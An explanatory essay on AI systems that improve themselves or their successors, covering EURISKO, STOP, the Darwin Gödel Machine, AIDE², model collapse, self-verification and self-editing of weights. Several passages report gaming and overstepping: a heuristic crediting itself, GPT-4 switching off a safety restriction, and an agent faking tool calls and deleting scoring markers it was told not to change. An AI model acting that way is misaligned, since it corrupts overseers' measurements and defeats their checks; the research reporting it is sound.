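Natural selection and human culture both worked without a builder that understood its product, so they don't show that an AI needs some minimum understanding to improve its successors. They are weaker evidence that successors also become better at building their own successors, though Lenski's experiment has one small example. Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates, which gave selection more variants to work on, and they gained fitness faster than the others.

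## Agents that rewrite their own code

By chance, a few of Lenski's bacterial populations became faster at improving. A program that can edit its own source code might do so by design, and engineers have been building such programs since about 1980. Nearly all their experiments measure whether the edited program is better at some task. Only a few measure whether it is also better at making the next edit, which recursive self-improvement requires.

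### EURISKO

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO out of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Some of its heuristics created, edited and rated other heuristics, and could also work on themselves. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) recounts EURISKO's best-known success, at the 1981 national championship of Traveller TCS, a war game about space fleets. The program designed fleets, simulated battles and changed its strategy after defeats. It won, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat regularly reviewed its new heuristics and removed bad ones, and he put his own share of the credit at about 60%.

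EURISKO gave each heuristic a score for usefulness, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a discovery. One heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something. Its score climbed almost to the maximum, although it had discovered nothing. Researchers now use the term "reward hacking" for raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

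In a 1984 paper, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why this line of work had slowed. EURISKO's predecessor, AM, had rediscovered parts of elementary mathematics by making small edits to short programs in the language Lisp. They argued that AM had worked largely because Lisp suits mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often gives another meaningful one. As AM's definitions grew longer, fewer edits produced anything sensible, and AM could not write good new heuristics for the concepts it had found. Lenat therefore had EURISKO store each heuristic as many small named parts, so that changing one part would usually leave a workable rule. Progress in both programs depended on a notation chosen by a person, much as evolution in Tierra depended on Ray's instruction set.

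### STOP, a loop that needed a good enough model

Language models can make sensible edits to long programs in ordinary programming languages, which removes much of Lenat's difficulty. Modern systems run a loop in which a model proposes a change to an agent's scaffold, a program runs the changed agent on a set of tasks and scores it, and a selection rule keeps or discards the change. The next round starts from whatever the rule kept.

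Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this loop to a short program they called an improver. The improver receives another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also receive its own code. In symbols,

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L),

where Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the average score of the programs that an improver produces for a set of test tasks. So û measures how well an improver improves other programs.

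The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A program has to work out the rule and label new strings. Average performance on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but the same loop made the improver worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%.

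GPT-3.5 started ahead, scoring 65% with the original improver against GPT-4's 61%, partly because GPT-4 wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 also proposed reasonable search methods, such as genetic algorithms, but its code for them was often too simple or wrong. Other strategies it proposed, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little damage to a short puzzle program but broke the longer improver. Performance on the task therefore did not predict which model could sustain the loop, and the ability to write correct code for a complicated change mattered more.

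This is direct evidence that self-improvement requires a minimum competence, and that minimum was well below human level. GPT-4 could improve its own scaffold, even though Zelikman and colleagues did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts wrote by hand. But they tried only three models, and the threshold depends partly on the design of the loop. STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad round gives the next round a worse starting point. A loop that could return to an earlier version would have stalled with GPT-3.5 instead of declining. Zelikman and colleagues thought that better scaffolds and larger budgets might make up for a weaker model.

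One of the improvers that GPT-4 produced also worked on five new tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, the score rose from 21.2% with the original improver to 75.1%, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. These results show that the new improver is better at improving ordinary programs. It is less clear whether it is also better at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver may gain the first skill without the second.

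Like EURISKO, STOP found faults in its evaluator. One version returned its answers in an unexpected format, which made the scoring program report an accuracy of over 1,000%. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements, GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction in 0.42% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests and added an archive of ancestors. Their system starts with one coding agent that has just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing whole files. In each round:

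1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads the logs of the parent's failures and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. A program scores the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Selection favours parents with high scores and few working children. An agent's weight is

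1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and already has nine working children is therefore about as likely to be picked as a childless agent that solves only a fifth.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source software, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The agents had added tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them.

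The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot figures below come from a smaller set of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
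| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

Without the archive, the system barely progressed on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot, because one bad edit hampered all the later ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. As in Avida, a rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked that line of descent.

The second row gives the most direct evidence on whether the agents became better at improving agents. In that version, the archive still grew and the agents still changed, but the original agent made all the edits. Gains tapered off early. When improved agents made the edits, more of their children worked and the best child scored higher. This is the clearest published sign that an agent got better at producing successors by changing its own code.

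The evidence is still thin. The ten-point gap on Polyglot amounts to five tasks out of 50, and the paper reports repeat runs only for the full system. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the run in which the original agent did the editing cost $10,000, so the two runs had the same number of rounds but different budgets. The improved agents also controlled only part of the process, since the rule for choosing parents and the model that diagnosed failures stayed fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which agents can also edit the procedure for making changes.

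The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed a scoring check. Its underlying model sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop again to reduce this, scoring agents by hidden markers in their logs. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another got a perfect score after only two edits by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when agents could see it.

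### The best performer may be a poor parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a high coding score will also be good at editing itself. A team at KAUST, a Saudi university, tested that assumption in 2025 and found, according to The Decoder, that a high-scoring agent may have weaker descendants than one that looks less capable.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks and its children solve 30%, 35% and 40%, while agent B solves 40% and its children solve 45%, 50% and 55%. A rule based only on the parents' scores selects A. The team's Huxley Gödel Machine selects B because it pools the results of all of an agent's descendants. For each family, it randomly draws a plausible success rate, then expands the family with the highest draw. A family with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is sometimes expanded despite a poor start. This method outperformed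 earlier self-improving agents while using less computing time.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to each family's true productivity could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that productivity from the few descendants it has already built.

The Huxley system measures an agent's ability to improve more directly than a benchmark score does, but it uses the measurement to choose parents. If later generations were on average more productive parents than earlier ones, that would be further evidence of recursive improvement. A rising benchmark score does not establish that they are.

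Such systems' scores are also hard to compare because each project uses its own model and sample of tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50% for the Darwin system, 56.7% for the Huxley system on 60 tasks, and 78.3% for a 2026 system on 60 tasks with a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The newer model alone could account for much of that rise.

### AlphaEvolve speeds up its own model's training

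Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on code that helps train Gemini, the model it runs on. One version of Gemini proposes many changes to a program, a stronger version proposes fewer but more considered ones, and an automatic test scores the results. An evolutionary algorithm then picks which programs to develop further. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that AlphaEvolve made one of the matrix multiplication routines used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

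These two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. Further gains would have to come from other parts of the training program. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, did speed up Gemini's own training in production. But faster training delivers the same model slightly sooner or cheaper. It makes the next Gemini better at finding speed-ups only to the small extent that Google spends the savings on more training.

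### AIDE² and eight days without people

The start-up Weco AI applied the loop to agents that do machine learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries one edit after another. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system then grades the rewritten agent on a range of research and programming tasks and keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. The grade comes from data that the research agent never sees, and the fixed budget prevents it from earning a higher grade by spending more.

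The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. In two more complete runs, the system kept two and four rewrites.

The highest of many noisy grades is partly due to luck, so results on tasks that weren't used for selection are more informative. On four such benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent. One of them involved weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. Progress was uneven, though, as the agent from step 47 did better than the final one, from step 85, on two of the four.

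The successful rewrites dealt with problems that human engineers would recognise. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and put the full history of its work into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, and every five steps it continues its best solution so far in a different style. It also uses a short summary instead of the full history. On the four outside benchmarks, this made typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, so the same budget allowed more attempts. Some of the new code was useless. For example, a rule meant to discount lucky high scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

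Reward hacking became less common even though the grade did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the speed-ups carried over to real training code. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the commercial agent. There were only 38 tests, so the difference between the final agent and the commercial one is about three tests.

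### Whether AIDE² became better at improving

Weco's human-built commercial agent proposed all seven rewrites. The eight-day run therefore shows a fixed agent improving another agent, rather than an agent becoming steadily better at improving itself.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for that separately, in what they call the "ignition test". They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs began with the step-47 agent as the one to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the commercial agent. The step-47 agent reached its final range in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive.

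Tying with the commercial agent is a respectable result for a descendant of a stripped-down program. But the test cannot show that the rewrites made that descendant better at improving agents, because it did not include the starting agent in the outer role. If the starting agent had also reached 0.78 in that role, the first five rewrites would have improved its descendant's research skill but not its ability to improve agents.

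The averages in both arms are also very close to the main run's 0.778. That may be a coincidence, or the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash, the model that ran the research agent, may limit results to about that level. Rerunning the loop with a stronger model in the research agent would help distinguish these explanations.

Weco's own scale for self-improvement, which 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes, has four levels:

- At level 0, an agent can run the loop, but people improve the code faster.
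- At level 1, the loop is a better use of money than human engineering.
- At level 2, the improved agent is also a better improver.
- At level 3, progress keeps accelerating on a constant budget.

Weco claims only level 1. In their survey, Chen and colleagues mention a related problem, "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers get better results from one project to the next but don't accumulate knowledge of how to do research.

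### The cost of checking

Testing a new agent costs far more than proposing one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 a task. Confirming a one-point gain near a 50% success rate takes about 20,000 tasks, which at that price would cost about $117,000 per agent, over five times the cost of the whole run. Self-improving systems therefore accept many changes on weak evidence. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a worse agent can become the basis for all later rewrites because of one lucky grade.

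The price of scoring an agent depends heavily on the model and the tasks. With the smaller model o3-mini, scoring an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost only $5. Researchers have also found ways to test less. The Darwin system gives each new agent ten tasks and goes on to larger sets only if the agent does well enough. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* explains that the Red Queen Gödel Machine, from July 2026, adds a reviewer agent that judges the work before the full test. The reviewer evolves together with the coding agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* studies how to score edits before anyone runs them.

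Cheaper models can also do much of the searching. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a version of the Red Queen system that used open models for much of the work came close to ChatGPT's performance at reviewing papers and cut the cost of the search about 13-fold. Nic Lane, one of the researchers, called this "a narrow result".

Early screening can reject a version that scores badly but would have had excellent descendants. A reviewer that evolves with the agents still needs the full test as an outside check.

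Testing whether an agent has become better at making improvements takes more computation than any other test, because each measurement requires a complete run of the loop, which includes dozens of tests of other agents. This is why Weco stopped at three runs for each agent and why the published evidence on this point is so weak. Improved agents may be no better at making improvements, or the experiments so far may have been too small to detect the difference.

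### The limit set by a fixed model

STOP, the Darwin and Huxley machines and AIDE² all change the scaffold, the code around a language model, but not the model's weights. A better scaffold can get much better results from the same model. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of 20, a scaffold that makes 20 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer will solve it 64% of the time. But if the model would never solve the task, more attempts do not help. New tools, or a better way to divide the task into parts, may make it solvable, though the model still has to be able to carry out each part.

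The benefit of a scaffold also varies greatly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched their evolved SWE-bench agent to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent on the same model. With o3-mini, the evolved agent solved 33% and the starting agent 23%. Their evolved Polyglot agent gained just over one percentage point with each of two other Claude models. They also note that as models improve, simpler scaffolds are enough for current coding benchmarks, which suggests that newer models already do some of what scaffolds used to do.

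Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler reached its limit because it could apply only a fixed set of optimisations to itself. A fixed language model can generate a much wider range of changes, but it too may run out of useful ones that it can implement correctly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose letting the agent rewrite the script that trains its own model. They left this for future work because each trial would then require training a model, which would cost more than the few hundred dollars of testing it requires now.

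## Models trained on their own or weaker models' output

Improving a model's weights, rather than its scaffold, usually takes more training, which requires data. Models can generate unlimited text, but a model that merely imitates its own output learns nothing new and may get worse. Developers still get good results from training on model output, mostly because they select which outputs to keep.

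### How copying loses rare cases

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied successive generations of a model, each trained on text its predecessor wrote. They describe a decline they call model collapse, in which rare cases disappear first. Later, the output varies much less and bears little resemblance to the original data.

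Chance alone can cause this, as in Zenil's argument about models that imitate samples of their own output. Suppose each model learns the word frequencies of a 10,000-word corpus perfectly, then generates 10,000 words by sampling from those frequencies, and the next model learns from the result. The table gives the approximate chance that a word has permanently disappeared.

| Appearances in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
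|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically zero | under 0.01% | 14% |

A word ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives the same rule and concludes that forgetting is slow, at least in models this simple.

Real networks also introduce errors because they may be unable to represent the true pattern or may fail to find it in training. Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on their predecessors' output, kept part of that gain but did worse than the first. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text,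 performance fell only slightly. The researchers generated the training text for later generations with a search procedure that favours likely wording, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away old data each time they train a model. They trained successive small language models on children's stories, each from scratch. When each new batch of generated stories replaced the previous one, the error on unseen stories rose with every generation. When the new batch was added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell.

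The larger training set did not explain the difference. In a control experiment, the data grew just as fast but came entirely from the latest model, and quality still declined, though more slowly. The original stories protected the later models because they came from outside the loop, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them rather than people.

A simple statistical model, a straight-line fit repeated over many generations, shows why the three policies differ. Each generation adds some error to what it inherits:

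- If new data replace old data of the same size, every generation adds the same amount, so the error after n generations is proportional to n.
- If the replacement data grow with each generation, generation i adds an amount proportional to 1/i. The total grows like the logarithm of n, which is slow but has no limit.
- If all the data accumulate, generation i adds at most an amount proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds about 1.64, so the error stays bounded.

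Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates images of faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) adds that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to stop collapse, and calculates that more human data is required than earlier work implied.

Even when this remedy works, it only stops successive models from getting worse. For them to improve, the training data must contain something better than what the current model typically writes.

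### What selection adds

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested selection on arithmetic problems. One model generated 10 million solved examples, 50 times as many as it had learned from, and a second model trained on them. Without selection, the second model was less accurate than the first. When a perfect checker removed the bad examples, accuracy nearly doubled. The second model began to outperform the first when the checker scored around 0.6, on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and perfect selection scores 1.

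A model can improve by training on its own answers even if it judges them imperfectly. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when judging its answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. If training on them makes the model that accurate, its score rises from 40% to 64% with no outside help. The gain comes from the model's existing ability to judge answers, which filtering uses to improve the answers it gives.

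In general, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, where a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and b is the share of wrong ones it accepts. If a and b are equal, accuracy doesn't change. With the figures above, accuracy would rise from 64% to 83% and then 93%, and would approach 100% if the judge's mistakes were random.

They usually are not. If the judge consistently prefers a particular wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, filtering makes those wrong answers more common with every round, and accuracy levels off near 80%.

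*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a simple statistical model with an outside judge that can only accept or reject the model's outputs. Retraining improves the model at first, but in the long run pulls it towards the judge's estimate of the truth. A stricter judge changes how fast this happens, but not where the model ends up. Unless the judge is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse.

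The early gains can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The resulting digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, but retraining without the filter ruined the digits.

### The gap between judging and producing

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can gain from its own judgement. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering minus the accuracy before, which is 64 − 40 = 24 points in the example above. They also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest possible gain. For a single question with those figures, this is 24/60, or 40%.

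The experiments used base models of up to 72 billion parameters and sampled 128 answers to each question. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap with nearly every method of checking, although they got some answers right. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, provided that the models reasoned in writing before scoring an answer. When models only labelled answers "correct" or "incorrect", even some medium-sized ones gained nothing.

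A task that is easy to check in principle, such as sudoku, can still be too hard for a model to check. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of 4-by-4 puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, but three smaller versions gained practically nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included examples of checking mathematics but not of checking sudoku.

So this kind of self-improvement requires a minimum level of competence, which the larger models reached well before any model was a good researcher. But more competence did not make the loop last longer. Repeating the process with four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Part of the two smaller models' apparent gain came from learning the required answer format.

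The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely than before to get a question right if given a few attempts, but less likely if given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones. These experiments reused a fixed set of questions and added no outside information, so they don't show how long improvement would last in a loop with new problems.

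Facts seemed to be an exception to the usual advantage of judging answers over producing them. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either has met a fact in training or has not, so checking adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that this is too simple. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. Every model learned to recognise a fact before it could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged the models' ability to produce the invented facts much more than their ability to recognise them.

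The gap for facts therefore depends on how often they appear in a model's training data. With too little exposure the model can do neither task, with somewhat more it can do only one, and with enough it can usually do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same three stages on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which receive different amounts of coverage. An average over trivia questions can hide the middle stage.

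Davidson and colleagues also found that models trained on a changed version of a fact produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model that filters its own training data could therefore let outdated statements through.

### AlphaZero's perfect judge

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of each game determined who had won, so its training did not depend on a judge that could be mistaken or out of date.

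AlphaZero's network takes a position and estimates the best moves and the likely winner. A search procedure uses those estimates to look several moves ahead, which usually yields a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network to choose the searched move directly and to predict the game's actual result, so the next search starts from better estimates. Search improves on the network's own answers, much as filtering does for a language model, and the game's result corrects errors in the search.

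AlphaZero started with random play and learned by playing against itself, so it is a clear case of a weak system training a strong one over many rounds. Its opponent improved as it did, so the games never became too easy. But chess is finite, and no player can do better than perfect play. Research, like most tasks outside games, also lacks a way to score results instantly, without error and with almost no compute.

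### Models that set their own problems

A language model needs problems to train on as well as a judge of its answers. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which models write the problems themselves. Absolute Zero's model writes programming puzzles for itself, and running the code shows whether its answers are right. R-Zero makes two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that attempts them. The Challenger earns the most reward for problems that the Solver gets right about half the time, because training has nothing to reinforce when the Solver always or never succeeds.

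The two systems check answers differently. R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. That works on easy problems, but the Challenger aims for problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, where the most common answer is least reliable. A better Challenger therefore makes R-Zero more likely to accept wrong answers. The other system checks answers by running code, which remains just as accurate when the puzzles get harder.

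Chen and colleagues report that such loops work very well where a program can check the answers, but that they are unstable. One study they cite attributes a loop's survival to control over which examples enter the training set and a reward tied to something real, and finds that the loop collapses by default if either fails. Problem-setters also tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn reward, which leaves the solver with less and less to learn. Artificial evolution stagnates in a similar way when its environment offers no new niches.

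Another method, SPIN, trains a model to write text that is harder to distinguish from human examples than its previous version's text was. Researchers proved that this process converges on the human examples, so the model stops improving once its text matches them.

### A model that edited its own weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) let a model write its own training examples and choose the training settings, but ordinary training still changed the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) had models edit their weights directly.

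Zhang and colleagues had argued that a model's weights are far too large to fit in its context window. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model tools to work on its weights. The model received its graded answers to practice math problems and could write code to inspect and change its weights. It could also examine the signals passing between its layers and run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked every form of automatic training.

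In eight sessions with the largest model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the software tested the model's final edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted three of the eight edits.

| Session | Outcome | Accuracy on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 57.2% |
| 1 | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 3 to 7 | No edit submitted | |
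| 8 | Submitted | 63.8% |

Every session started from the original weights, so the edit in session 8 did not build on the one in session 2. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, but this depended on their order. Had the sessions run in reverse, with each submitted edit replacing the last, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%. The experiment therefore shows that the model could improve itself once, in several separate attempts. It does not test whether an edited model would be better at making the next edit, which Fan and colleagues leave for future work.

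The gain also came from correcting a specific fault. The original model often found the answer and then repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit in session 8 raised one kind of setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers that had it, and fewer answers ran out of space. The edit probably helped more by letting the model deliver solutions it could already find than by teaching it new mathematics.

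Smaller models failed with the same tools. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions both added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion version broke itself in every test and withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. The 27-billion version compared its internal signals on finished and unfinished answers, edited where they differed, and dropped edits that tested badly. Fan and colleagues conclude that the larger model's contribution was good experimental practice around the edit.

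These comparisons cover one model family and only one complete self-editing session for each smaller model, which is too little evidence to locate a threshold. Testing speed also mattered. In an earlier session with slow tests, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit. When shorter answers allowed it to run more tests, it found an edit that raised accuracy on new problems by 1.1 points.

A second task gave each model a copy of itself with noise added to eight rows of one matrix. The 27-billion-parameter model found the damaged matrix and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. But it also altered 19 undamaged matrices, and accuracy would have reached 55% with only its change to the damaged one.

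### Weak teachers and strong students

In all these loops, a model learns from itself or from a judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, examines what happens when a model learns from a much weaker one. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model to stand in for the people.

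They trained a weak model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 81%, and the same student would have scored 90% with correct labels, then the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

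Models trained on a weaker model's labels consistently did better than the weaker model. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, using a training rule that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The method worked much less well for training a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

A student model can surpass its teacher because the correct rule is often easier for it to learn than the teacher's errors. If a teacher mislabels one film review in five at random, no simple pattern fits the mistakes, so a strong model that already has a concept of praise will learn to label reviews by whether they praise the film. Consistent mistakes are more harmful because the student can learn them as part of the task.

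This result is encouraging but limited evidence that below-human systems can keep improving their successors. GPT-4 had already gained strong abilities in pretraining, and the weak model's labels drew them out. A below-human system may therefore be able to supervise the last stage of training a stronger model, if that model's abilities come from another source.

Selection by a weak judge is less dependable. Song and colleagues had one model filter another's answers and found that gains rose with the judge's ability and fell with the ability of the model being judged, because a strong model's errors are harder to spot. Using a smaller model to check a larger one did not reliably produce any gain. A fixed judge therefore becomes less useful as successors improve.

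### Ranking evaluators by reliability

The ranking of evaluators by Chen and colleagues has four levels.

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers | Covers few tasks |
| Running the result | Software tests, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | Reward models, language models as judges | No better than its own competence |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement between answers | Easiest to game |

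They call the link between this ranking and the strength of self-improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Part of the pattern may arise because gains are easier to demonstrate where a reliable test exists. But experiments also support it. In one they cite, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

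Training a model on its own confidence rewards the mistakes it is most sure of. A judge with the same weights tends to make the same mistakes.

Even a reliable evaluator is not enough to sustain improvement. Chen and colleagues describe training runs on programming tasks in which the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward came from a real test of correctness. An initial gain is sometimes possible without an evaluator. Another project improved a model's programming by changing how it sampled from the model, then training the model on those samples without checking them. It is not known how far such gains can go, or how little outside information would be enough to keep a loop improving indefinitely.

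AI research draws on several of these levels. Running code and measuring pretraining loss give fairly reliable answers, but deciding whether a proposed experiment is sound usually takes a learned judge. The SoundnessBench benchmark tested twelve frontier models on this judgement, using 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine learning conference, with human reviewers' ratings as the standard. All twelve tended to be too optimistic, so a lab that relied on them to choose experiments would spend computing time on unsound ones.

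## Tests of AI systems on machine-learning research

SoundnessBench tests only how well models rate other people's proposals. A system that builds its own successor also has to devise experiments, run them and interpret the results, and in 2026 several groups tested agents on this wider range of tasks. Some gave the agent a working program and a metric to improve. Others asked it to invent a method, or gave it a research question and left nearly every other decision to it. Agents did well when they had a metric to improve, and much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

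### A contest to train a small model faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as efficiently as possible. In one version, entrants may change only the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and a few related settings. Whoever reaches a pretraining loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps holds the record. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect set 18 AI models to work on this version. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, each on a computer with eight H200 graphics chips and no internet access.

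The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, while the best human entry reportedly needs 2,600. To set a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from random seeds it could not choose. The average loss had to fall below the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. For most models, the company started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one. The table shows the best run for six of the models. The last column gives the steps the agent saved as a share of the 690 between the starting recipe and the human record.

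| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Length of run | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 leads Opus 5 partly because its run lasted three times as long. After a day it was only 35 steps ahead, and two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

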